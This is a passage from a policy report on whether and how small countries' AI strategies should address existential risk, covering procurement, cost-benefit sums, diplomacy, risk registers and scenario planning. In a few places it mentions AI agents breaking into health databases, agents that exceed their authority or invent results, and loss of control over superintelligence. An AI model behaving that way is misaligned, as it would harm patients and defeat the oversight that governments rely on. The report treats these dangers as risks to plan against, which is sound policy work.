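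An AI Unit already exists to coordinate the work, but the National AI Council was still "to be constituted" when the strategy came out. The government gives no total budget or staff numbers. It concedes that its highly specialised AI talent is limited, and it hopes for money and expertise from the World Bank, the African Development Bank and the UN.

### Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago, which has about 1.4 million people, put AI in the name of a ministry before it had an AI strategy. In September 2026 the Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence was still developing a National AI Framework, according to UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026). UNDP's account of the work covers trustworthy public services, accountability and people's ability to question automated decisions, but doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control. The EU and CAF, a Latin American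 development bank, support the work, but UNDP gives no figures for staff or spending.

Oversight of AI is spread across several institutions, as in Rwanda. Officials and others whom UNDP consulted therefore chose procurement as a way to gain some control without waiting for a law. Before signing a contract, a ministry can question the vendor closely and write its expectations into the terms.

The country is one of eleven countries and territories in the UNDP report that gave the account its title. UNDP found that many of the most consequential AI decisions happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, and that civil servants often make them without clear guidance. An assessor therefore has good reason to read a few contracts as well as the strategy. If a supplier adds an AI agent to office software that a ministry already uses, the ministry may acquire the agent without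 anyone deciding to.

Contracts could also help with more serious failures. A government could require a supplier to warn it promptly of incidents, as Estonia could ask of OpenAI, to record what its agents do, and to let officials suspend them. Trinidad and Tobago is a tiny customer, so it may have to accept the largest companies' standard terms, although several Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance of negotiating. A contract also gives no protection against an agent whose developer sells nothing to the government.

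The procurement system may need reform before it can do this job. UNDP's (2026) work on digital foundations in small island states lists rigid procurement processes, institutional silos and weak coordination among the main obstacles. Slow purchasing would be a particular problem if a ministry had to replace a withdrawn model.

### What Namibia's assessment put first

Namibia has about three million people. UNESCO assessed its AI readiness with the national research commission and published the result in 2025. Van der Walt reports in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that the main gaps were a lack of AI rules, limited expertise, weak infrastructure and low public awareness. The data protection law was still a draft bill, although the government was planning digital services that rely on personal data. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation adds that Namibia had no law on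 buying AI, and that UNESCO recommended a regulatory framework, data protection laws and national AI institutions. The government was then preparing its first AI strategy.

This order seems reasonable. A country without a data protection law has trouble protecting people from a clinic that is careless with their records, and would have more trouble protecting them from a frontier model. Several of the gaps also matter for extreme risks. In many countries, data protection law requires organisations to report stolen records. Without that requirement, a Namibian hospital might not tell anyone that an AI agent had stolen its files. Policymakers who understand AI would also be better able to judge a warning from abroad.

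One of UNESCO's recommendations, rigorous testing of AI systems used in critical infrastructure, bears on severe failures. Van der Walt lists food, water and energy among the priority sectors for AI. An assessor could therefore ask how Namibia would run its water supply by hand if the AI failed. That question would be more useful than a finding that the country lacks a strategy on human extinction.

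### Unequal access as the more urgent danger

When leaders of developing countries spoke about AI at the UN in September 2026, they mostly talked about inequality and having a say in the rules. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Countries much smaller than hers made the same case. Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, said that "the next great divide between nations must not be digital". He counted computing power, data, skills, energy and investment as part of access, as well as an internet connection, according to his government's release in SKN Pulse, *The Next Great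 Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026).

In early 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in poorer ones, and UNDP reports that the gap is growing. AI works well in fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The World Bank said in August that developing countries could achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly fixed shortages of power, connectivity and skills. This sounds optimistic, but even a small part of that progress would save many lives in a country with one doctor per 10,000 patients. Those people will certainly die if nothing changes, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is.

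Few of these leaders explicitly ranked access above survival, but they spent most of their time on access. This is understandable, since they can do something about it at home. Their complaint also overlaps with existential risk researchers' worry about concentrated power. In the foreword to Namibia's assessment, UNESCO's Lidia Brito objects that two countries and a dozen companies dominate the industry, which she expects to increase inequality.

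The main reply is that small developing countries would have the least means to respond to a global failure. UNDP observes that problems with AI surface faster in small states and are "harder to absorb". It was writing about public services, but the point probably holds for larger shocks. If an AI-driven attack stopped payments and shipping for a month, Mauritius, which imports most of its food, would be in trouble sooner than France and would have fewer engineers to repair the damage.

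This reply works best for catastrophes that the world survives. Mauritius would be no worse off than France in an existential catastrophe, and it can help prevent one mainly through diplomacy.

Countries can pursue access and safety together in those negotiations. When António Guterres opened the General Assembly debate, he asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging risks and cooperate on testing, and he asked that developing countries share in the benefits, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (2026). Small developing states could offer their votes for international testing in return for training, computing power and access to the results. The September 2026 Call already contains part of that bargain.

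So far, small developing countries have said little about loss of control itself. The release on Hanley's speech doesn't mention it. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, told the Assembly that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. The clearest warning from a small state outside Europe came from Singapore's Balakrishnan, and Singapore is a rich country. Rwanda, Mauritius, Trinidad and Tobago and Namibia were not among the Call's original signatories, though nine more countries joined later.

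Small island states have overcome a similar weakness in climate negotiations. They produce hardly any of the world's greenhouse gases, but by negotiating as a group they helped get the 1.5-degree goal into the Paris Agreement. Saint Kitts and Nevis supports a Caribbean AI Task Force, which could draft a regional position on loss of control so that each government would not need its own expert.

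## Arguments for and against covering existential risk in a small country's strategy

People who argue about existential risk and small states often fail to separate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether this particular government can affect it, and whether an AI strategy is the right document for it. Someone can answer yes to one and no to another. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but he argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers cannot change how American and Chinese companies build it. He still wants those countries to have ambitious AI strategies, because he expects misuse and economic disruption to hit them hard.

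### Whether the risk is serious enough to plan for

A state's most basic duty is to keep its people alive. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, compares the risk of dying in a global catastrophe with the risk of dying in a car accident. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, more than half of humanity. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A Norwegian would face about the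 same risk from catastrophe but a much lower risk on the roads.

This argument depends on the risk estimates, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. Shulman and Thornley concede that their AI figures are the most speculative of the three, and they mention a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, thinks the danger is very small. A finance minister could reasonably object that nobody can budget for a probability that might be 10 per cent or close to zero.

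*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an imaginary planner who weighs the economic growth that AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. Even with probabilities as low as LeCun's, which the model sets at 1 per cent, the planner would give up at least a tenth of all consumption every year to avoid the risk. But the planner acts for the whole world and can eliminate the risk completely, which no available measure would do. The result still shows that a government can take the subject seriously without first deciding whether the probability is 1 or 10 per cent. It would not persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion, but for everyone else, whether a proposed measure would work matters more than the exact probability.

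Boyd and Wilson argue that governments already plan for solar storms and other rare disasters, so for consistency they should plan for AI disasters too. One weakness in this argument is that officials prepare for a solar storm by planning for power cuts, because they can't prevent the storm itself. Treating AI the same way would mean planning for its consequences, but after extinction nobody would be left to carry out the plan. Consistency therefore supports covering AI disasters that people would survive, but it supports prevention only if the government has some means of preventing AI disasters. Small states sometimes help prevent disasters that would start elsewhere. For example, Norway and New Zealand host monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty.

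### What a small reduction in the risk is worth

Governments routinely put a price on preventing a death, based on how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying or how much extra they want to be paid for a dangerous job. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million. Suppose a country of 5 million people uses a lower figure of $5 million, and some measure cuts the chance of human extinction by one in ten million.

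expected deaths averted = cut in probability × population

The measure averts 0.5 expected deaths at home, a benefit of $2.5 million, and 820 among the world's 8.2 billion people, a benefit of $4.1 billion. If it costs $10 million, the country pays four times what its own residents gain, but the worldwide benefit is 410 times the cost.

Nobody can measure such a small effect, and the value rises and falls in proportion to it.

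| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths averted at home | Value at home | Value worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.005 | $25,000 | $41 million |
| 1 in ten million | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $4.1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | $250 million | $410 billion |

An honest guess about the effect of a diplomatic campaign could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. At the bottom of the table, the campaign would justify a whole new agency. At the top, it would pay for a few trips to Geneva. The ratio between the last two columns stays the same, however. Whatever the effect, residents of a country of 5 million receive one part in 1,640 of the benefit. (A single price per life is a simplification, since poorer countries generally use lower figures.)

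Shulman and Thornley project that a ten-year American programme on AI safety, pandemic defences and nuclear risk would cost less than $400 billion and cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using the lowest official value per life and a steep discount for the delay, they find that this reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should pay for the programme even if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens. The 0.1 points are a judgement, which they call a low bar. AI work makes up at most $10 billion of the cost, and they do not estimate its effect separately.

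If cost and effect scale down together, their programme costs $40 million for each one-in-ten-million reduction in existential risk. At $5 million per death averted, a country of 5 million would pay $16 for every dollar of benefit to its own people. A country would need about 80 million people to justify paying for it alone, which Germany only just has.

The spending is much easier to justify if countries pool the cost. If everyone shared the $40 million in proportion to population, the small country would pay about $24,400 and its people would still get $2.5 million worth of safety. Shulman and Thornley make the same point with a hypothetical $1 trillion programme that would be too expensive for the United States alone but good value for a coalition.

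Pooling creates a free-rider problem. If the small country keeps its $24,400 and the others go ahead, its people lose only about $1,500 worth of safety. Every other small country can make the same calculation. A minister might also point out that other countries make the biggest decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the United States and China in charge and favours limiting the number of parties so that the agreement can respond quickly. Other states might join the governing council if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but hardly any small state has either.

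Governments have ways around this problem. A country can promise to pay only if others do, which makes its own share have a larger effect. The group can also keep some benefits for its members, such as early warnings and test results. Voters may also care about foreigners. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration counted harm to people abroad when it estimated the social cost of carbon emissions. They also argue that governments should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. At $5 a year each, that comes to $25 million a year in a country of 5 million, enough to pay its share of a thousand programmes like the one above. A government can ask its citizens whether they would pay this.

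All these sums count only people alive now. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, included later generations in a calculation for New Zealand. They valued a year of life at NZ$45,000 and counted 585 million years of life over the next thousand years, giving less weight to later ones. They also assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year. On those assumptions, New Zealand could rationally spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate the risk. If only New Zealanders alive at the time count, the figure falls to about NZ$3 billion. Both figures are upper limits, because no New Zealand government could eliminate the risk, however much it spent. Boyd and Wilson add that working with other countries could vastly reduce the cost.

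The expected benefits of reducing existential risk become enormous over longer horizons. If New Zealand kept a population of six million for the remaining billion years in which the Earth may be habitable, about 75 trillion more people would live there. If they all count equally, reducing existential risk by one in ten million would save 7.5 million expected lives in New Zealand alone, which would justify almost any sacrifice by people living today. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason to keep such arguments out of government budgets, because voters would reject the resulting policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more than governments now do.

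Measures that mainly protect a country's own residents need a different test. Suppose that a plan for running hospitals without their computers would save 100 lives in a national outage, and that such an outage has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The plan would avert one expected death a year, a benefit worth $5 million that goes entirely to the country's own residents. This is twice the home value of the measure against extinction, although the disaster is far smaller. The government doesn't need a coalition to justify the plan, and nobody else will do the work for it. Wilson and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of test to closing New Zealand's border in a pandemic, counting lost tourism revenue among the costs, and found that closure could be worthwhile in a severe pandemic. The hospital plan would not reduce the risk of extinction, and a government should not count it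 as if it did.

### Whether a small state has any influence

A small country can suffer from AI that it had no part in building. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that most countries without frontier models "capture all the risk" and few of the benefits. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) likewise describes governments that fear missing out on AI while bearing the brunt of its harms. This gives a government a reason to care, but no means of acting. The argument also applies better to job losses and cyberattacks than to extinction, which would kill people in the countries building AI too.

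Leicht makes the most thorough case that such countries have no leverage. He argues that if European rules became a real burden, frontier developers would enlist the American government to get around them. In his view, the UN cannot force a major power to do anything, and no American administration would let foreigners dictate its AI policy, because refusing is popular at home and control over the technology is a strategic priority. He also argues that overstretched governments that use their goodwill on a global mission would neglect their own interests and get little in return.

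Much of what has happened since he wrote this in January 2026 supports him. Donald Trump rejected international control of AI the day after Norway and Finland launched the September 2026 Call, and the EU had not fined a frontier developer by mid-October. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined what places without a frontier developer had enacted by the end of July. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required a model developer to have its models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that tested models had the power to act on the results.

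But small states can have kinds of influence that a map of legal duties doesn't measure. Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to agree on research priorities, and the Norwegian and Finnish initiative helped lead to a declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. "No influence" is therefore too strong, since other governments and some companies did respond. Leicht is right about the outcome so far, because none of these governments can yet show that a developer trained a model differently as a result.

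Supporters of coalitions think small states could do better by working together. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, told a panel in February that countries outside the two AI powers could shape safety practices by pooling resources and using their markets, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

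Market access may give a coalition less influence than it seems to. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply give demanding customers more paperwork. A rule that requires changes to the model itself is more likely to have effects abroad, because separate versions cost more to maintain. The market power in such a coalition would still come from its large members, so a small state has to contribute something else, such as a proposal, a vote or a willingness to keep raising the subject. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). That gives it a year of meetings with Sweden and Lithuania, which were not among the Call's first signatories.

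### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Such persistence once helped produce a major treaty. In 1958 Ireland had fewer than three million people, no nuclear weapons and no nuclear industry. That September its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, urged the UN General Assembly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, in a campaign the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll describes in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. NATO members disliked the idea because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies. Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and asked for a vote on one modest paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear states would make peace harder to keep. It passed with 37 votes in favour, none against and 44 abstentions.

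He proposed the plan again every year. *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, which draws on declassified papers, recounts that American diplomats opposed it at first. In a cable to Paris in November 1960, the State Department was still telling its diplomats to press NATO governments about the resolution's "restrictive implications". The United States supported the plan only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. By then the Irish had worded their text to avoid the quarrel over NATO. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December 1961, and the major powers spent most of the next seven years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. Ireland was the first country to sign the treaty, in 1968, according to its Department of Foreign Affairs.

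Støre would recognise the objections Aiken faced at home. Opposition politicians said that "a tiny country" had no business commenting on great-power matters, and that he would make enemies in the United States. In January 1961 the deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, questioned how such a treaty would work in practice and objected that it would treat countries unequally. He had a point about inequality, since the treaty let five countries keep their weapons.

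With very few resources, Ireland contributed an idea, wording and four years of diplomacy, but it did not produce the agreement itself. Aiken left the detailed negotiations to the nuclear powers because he thought only they could build a global agreement and that they had a shared interest in doing so.

AI is a harder case. The nuclear treaty protected the superpowers' advantage by stopping other countries from getting what they already had, whereas control of frontier AI would restrict the leading countries' own companies. A loss of control over AI would threaten Americans and Chinese too, but that gives their governments a reason to accept restrictions only if they believe it is likely enough to justify slowing down. The treaty also took ten years, and an agreement on AI may be needed sooner. The precedent is therefore good evidence that a small state can get a subject onto the agenda and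 shape the eventual bargain, but weak evidence that this would happen in time with AI.

### Offending allies and deterring investment

Leicht warns that European governments have to fear outright American retaliation if they regulate American technology companies. Investment is another concern, and New Zealand's government promises stable policy partly to attract it. These are serious objections to a licensing law in one small market, because a developer could withhold its models, but they are weak objections to a passage in a strategy on who would take charge in an emergency, which costs investors nothing. A data-centre company might even prefer a country with a plan for system failures.

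A government that stays silent to protect its access to American models may lose it anyway. In June 2026, an American order barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, less than two weeks after the company had announced that it was extending one of them, Mythos, to institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues report. The order applied to countries whether or not they had criticised American policy. Washington later lifted it, and the episode doesn't prove that critics will never fare worse.

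Tone also matters. In 1959 Aiken worried that American agreements to share nuclear information with allies would undermine his campaign. An official advised him that a strong denunciation would backfire, so he made no formal protest and kept trying to persuade the Americans. A small state can likewise ask for incident reports and shared testing without accusing its ally of recklessness.

### Officials' time and present harms

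The most practical objection to covering existential risk is that small states already have too few AI experts. An official who works on it for a month has a month less for other work, such as the data protection law that Namibia still lacked in 2025. For a very poor country, this may be reason enough to leave the subject out for a year or two.

How much a shortage of staff should count against covering existential risk depends on the task. A national laboratory to test frontier models would need staff that a small country doesn't have. Reading the international scientific reports once a year and advising ministers on them would take one capable official a few weeks. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so most countries had added AI to the work of existing offices. This saves staff, but such an office may treat AI as another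 version of the problem it already handles. Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, told the February panel that developing countries would need to work closely with richer countries and companies to prepare for threats from AI.

Others worry that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Brookings published a version of this argument in 2025. It welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit and advised them to spend most of their time on more urgent problems because resources were limited. In New Zealand, Cassandra Mudgway was cautious about a focus on frontier models for a similar reason.

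This is a good argument for keeping existential risk in proportion. If a strategy had ten pages on extinction and one paragraph on fraud, readers in most ministries would rightly ignore it. But the Brookings essay also calls it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat, which they would struggle to do if their own strategy never mentioned it. The distinction between urgent and distant risks has also become less clear since 2025. When AI agents break into health databases, they harm patients now, and the incident is also a warning about how well people can control AI.

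The cheapest preparations are useful even if no existential catastrophe ever happens, so a government can justify them without settling much of the dispute. Shulman and Thornley make this argument about pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the defences they recommend would cost, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Similarly, a government can justify a plan for hospital computer failures by pointing to the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service.

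Low cost is a good argument for a measure only if the measure has some effect. A paragraph expressing concern costs even less but protects nobody. Most cheap preparations help only in disasters that people survive, so prevention still depends on diplomacy, which is also cheap but much less certain to work.

### Whether an AI strategy is the right document

A government that accepts that the risk is serious and that it can do something useful could still put its plans somewhere other than its AI strategy. Boyd and Wilson, for example, want one body to look at all extreme risks together. Civil protection officials know how to run an emergency, which the people who write AI strategies usually don't. Foreign ministries, which would negotiate any agreement, have their own policy documents. An AI strategy also lasts only a few years and binds nobody, so it is a poor place for duties that must survive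 a change of government.

The argument for covering existential risk in the AI strategy is that the strategy determines how dependent the country becomes on AI. A ministry that wants to put a chatbot in every clinic is creating a risk that emergency planners will have to manage, often without telling them. If the strategy and the emergency plan never refer to each other, officials could discover during a crisis that the manual system the emergency plan relies on was closed two years earlier to save money. Leicht also wants people who understand AI safety to help write national strategies, since he thinks the world is safer if governments think clearly about what advanced AI could do to them.

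The case for covering existential risk in an AI strategy depends heavily on what else the country publishes. Ireland has a public National Risk Assessment, so its AI strategy could deal with the subject in a sentence or two and refer readers there. New Zealand's risk register is secret, so the government would have to explain more in its AI strategy. A country writing its first strategy may have no other suitable document.

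A government that has looked at the evidence and thinks existential risk from AI is negligible can also say so in its strategy and give its reasons. Critics could then challenge those reasons, and a later government could check whether they still hold.

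## What a national strategy could say about existential risk

A small state's AI strategy could reasonably include ten items on existential risk: a statement of the risk, a responsible minister, an entry in the national risk assessment, access to independent evaluations, incident reporting, a plan for severe disruption, conditions on purchasing and data centres, a diplomatic position, a few specialist posts, and a list of events that would trigger a review. Most are cheap, but they do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, except for diplomacy and, in a few countries, control over data centres.

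### A statement of the risk

A government can state in a few sentences what could happen, how sure it is, and what it will do. In March 2026 a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI models may behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His statement is accurate, and even a sceptic could accept it. A government can take its definition of loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. ASIS International summarises that definition as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. The government should add that the worst outcome is human extinction, because many readers will otherwise imagine a faulty chatbot.

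The uncertainty is harder to put into words, because the published figures measure different things. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that the university ran with MIT. The resulting paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that they judged each of 24 risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. That figure is lower, despite covering a much longer period, partly because extinction is a far more extreme outcome. A minister who quoted either number alone would mislead people. A strategy could more safely say that experts disagree widely, and give the outcome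 and the period with any figure.

One official has to keep up with the evidence and revise the statement every year or so. The statement on its own does not assign anyone work on the risk.

### A minister and an office

If the strategy names a responsible minister, parliament knows whom to question and officials know whom to contact. When asked how the British government coordinates preparations across departments for loss of control, Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. Both are useful, but neither gives a health department official someone to contact.

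Australia had a similar gap in 2025. Greg Sadler, who led a study of AI threats there, said regulators were well placed to handle AI in medical devices and aviation. But the experts he surveyed found nobody in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose models (Australians for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025).

A small country can put someone in charge of existential risk from AI with a one-page order from the prime minister. The order has to name a deputy for nights and holidays and let the office demand answers from other ministries. The digital minister is probably the wrong choice, though the obvious candidate, because the same person has targets for AI adoption and might have to close a popular service. An office under the prime minister avoids that conflict, but prime ministers are busy and the work can easily end up with a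 junior adviser.

### An entry in the national risk assessment

Listing AI in the national risk assessment brings it to the attention of the people who plan for floods and power cuts. In 2025, Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, tested how this might look. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law to rate five threats to Australia, using the British government's risk method. For each threat, they judged how likely it was to cause at least moderate harm there within five years, how bad the harm would be, and whether existing government measures were adequate. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives the results, shown here as the percentage of experts who chose each rating.

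| Threat | More likely than not to cause at least moderate harm | Harm would be at least significant | Existing measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that make mistakes or invent results | 71 | 48 | 78 |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47 | 43 | 80 |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52 | 67 | 86 |
| Models that give people dangerous capabilities | 33 | 77 | 84 |
| Loss of control | 18 | 74 | 93 |

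"More likely than not" here means a chance of at least 55 per cent. Moderate harm starts at 9 deaths or A$20 million in damage, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. Catastrophic harm, the top category, means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage. Of the experts, 54 per cent expected harm on that scale from a loss of control.

Experts cited in The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) put the chance of a harmful loss of control within five years at 10 to 20 per cent. This would place loss of control close to pandemics in Britain's risk assessment. The experts' first priority, though, was AI that gives people dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. They put the chance of harm from such AI at 40 to 50 per cent.

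These ratings support an entry on AI, but they provide almost no evidence about extinction. A bad influenza season can kill 1,000 Australians, and an expert who expected 2,000 deaths would have ticked the same box as one who expected human extinction. Good Ancestors also campaigns for AI regulation, and the experts answered before the break-ins of 2026. A smaller country would need lower thresholds, since 1,000 deaths in Australia are equivalent, relative to population, to about 70 in a country of two million.

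The British method can also exclude the risk altogether. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment. Officials leave out of that assessment emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In February 2026 another minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the previous register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department had a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, as Parallel Parliament records. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, and the full document has an entry on the use and capability of AI.

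A small country could copy the idea of a separate list for slow risks, but if AI appears only there, nobody has to plan for a sudden failure. Two entries would be better, one about people gradually losing skills and influence and one about a particular emergency, such as an AI agent that stops all card payments for a week. Britain added several such emergencies to its register in July 2026, including cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure", according to Defence Online (2026). The entry on digital resilience draws on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world.

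### Choosing preparations without a probability

Ranking risks requires guessing how likely each one is, and even a confident guess can mislead planners. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country prepared for a disease spread by people with symptoms, and Covid-19 was also spread by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the capabilities a government would need in many different crises. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and has five steps.

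1. Choose the types of crisis. They chose loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with AI and cyberattacks with AI.
2. For each type, pick three features that can go either way, and write a scenario for every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has started to improve itself.
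3. List the government's possible capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
4. For each capability in each scenario, ask whether the situation calls for it, whether the government could use it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. Pick a decision rule and see which capabilities satisfy it most often.

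Writing a scenario for every combination keeps planners from writing eight versions of the same scenario. Of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

One of the decision rules looks for "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many futures and rarely backfire:

no-regret score = scenarios where the capability is relevant, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores at most 2 for side effects ÷ all scenarios

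Suppose an emergency phone line passes this test in six of eight scenarios, for a score of 0.75, and the power to disconnect a data centre passes in two, for a score of 0.25. The government would then set up the phone line first.

In the pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every rule. The main exception was a rule that counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came top, succeeding in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions succeeded in 4 per cent. This is discouraging for small states, because the things they can do cheaply help in many crises but seldom decide the outcome.

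Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of them might fail however good the others were. A small country will lack some. For example, it can't shut down computers in Texas and would have to ask the United States to do it.

No capability had more than two ratings, and Mengesha and colleagues don't hold strongly to the results. They also assume a generally competent government and don't say when a country should invest. But two of their suggestions need almost no money. A country could name a lead body for each type of crisis, and it could check which people at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would answer a call. In a full exercise, an expert who rates all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios makes 1,820 judgements. A small team could rate ten capabilities against eight scenarios, or 80 judgements, in a couple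 of days.

### Testing a draft against different futures

Officials can also ask whether a draft strategy would still make sense if AI developed in an unexpected way. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long exercise for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) sets out the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose them from the 30 possible combinations of five speeds of progress up to 2030, two answers to whether people can reliably control AI, and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one).

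| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI barely improves but becomes more reliable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is very capable but not yet at human level in everything | Linked systems fail, or people gradually lose influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Rivals each control a superintelligence | War | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
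| One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control a superintelligence | Human extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone building one |

A superintelligence here is an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual abilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them, so their selection doesn't show which outcomes are likely. They think people are unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, but they included scenarios with a controlled superintelligence because some companies are aiming for one.

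The second scenario is probably the most useful for a small country, because it exposes a dilemma in the country's plans to adopt AI. If the country uses too little AI, it falls behind its competitors. If it uses too much, critical systems could fail together and people could lose their say in decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that one country can keep its AI use at a sensible level unless others do the same.

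Another set of scenarios comes from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Winter-Levy and colleagues vary the speed of AI progress and the size of the gap between the best models and cheap or open-source ones, which gives four scenarios called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the incentive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise countries to gain leverage by supplying something that AI developers need. This is easier for the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, than for Mauritius. Their advice to keep options open and hedge against the worst cases applies to more countries.

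The Carnegie scenarios are mostly about access and economic position, so an official planning for loss of control also needs CIGI's. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five more. A small team can check its draft strategy against all of these scenarios in an afternoon and rewrite any promise that it could keep in only one of them.

### Independent evaluations

A country of two million can't test every frontier model, so it needs an agreement with an institute that tests some of them, such as the one Norway has with the British institute. Under a good agreement, a few officials could see confidential results and question the testers. In return, the country could second a specialist to the institute or offer tests in its own language. It would also have to protect developers' secrets, or the developers would object to the institute sharing its results.

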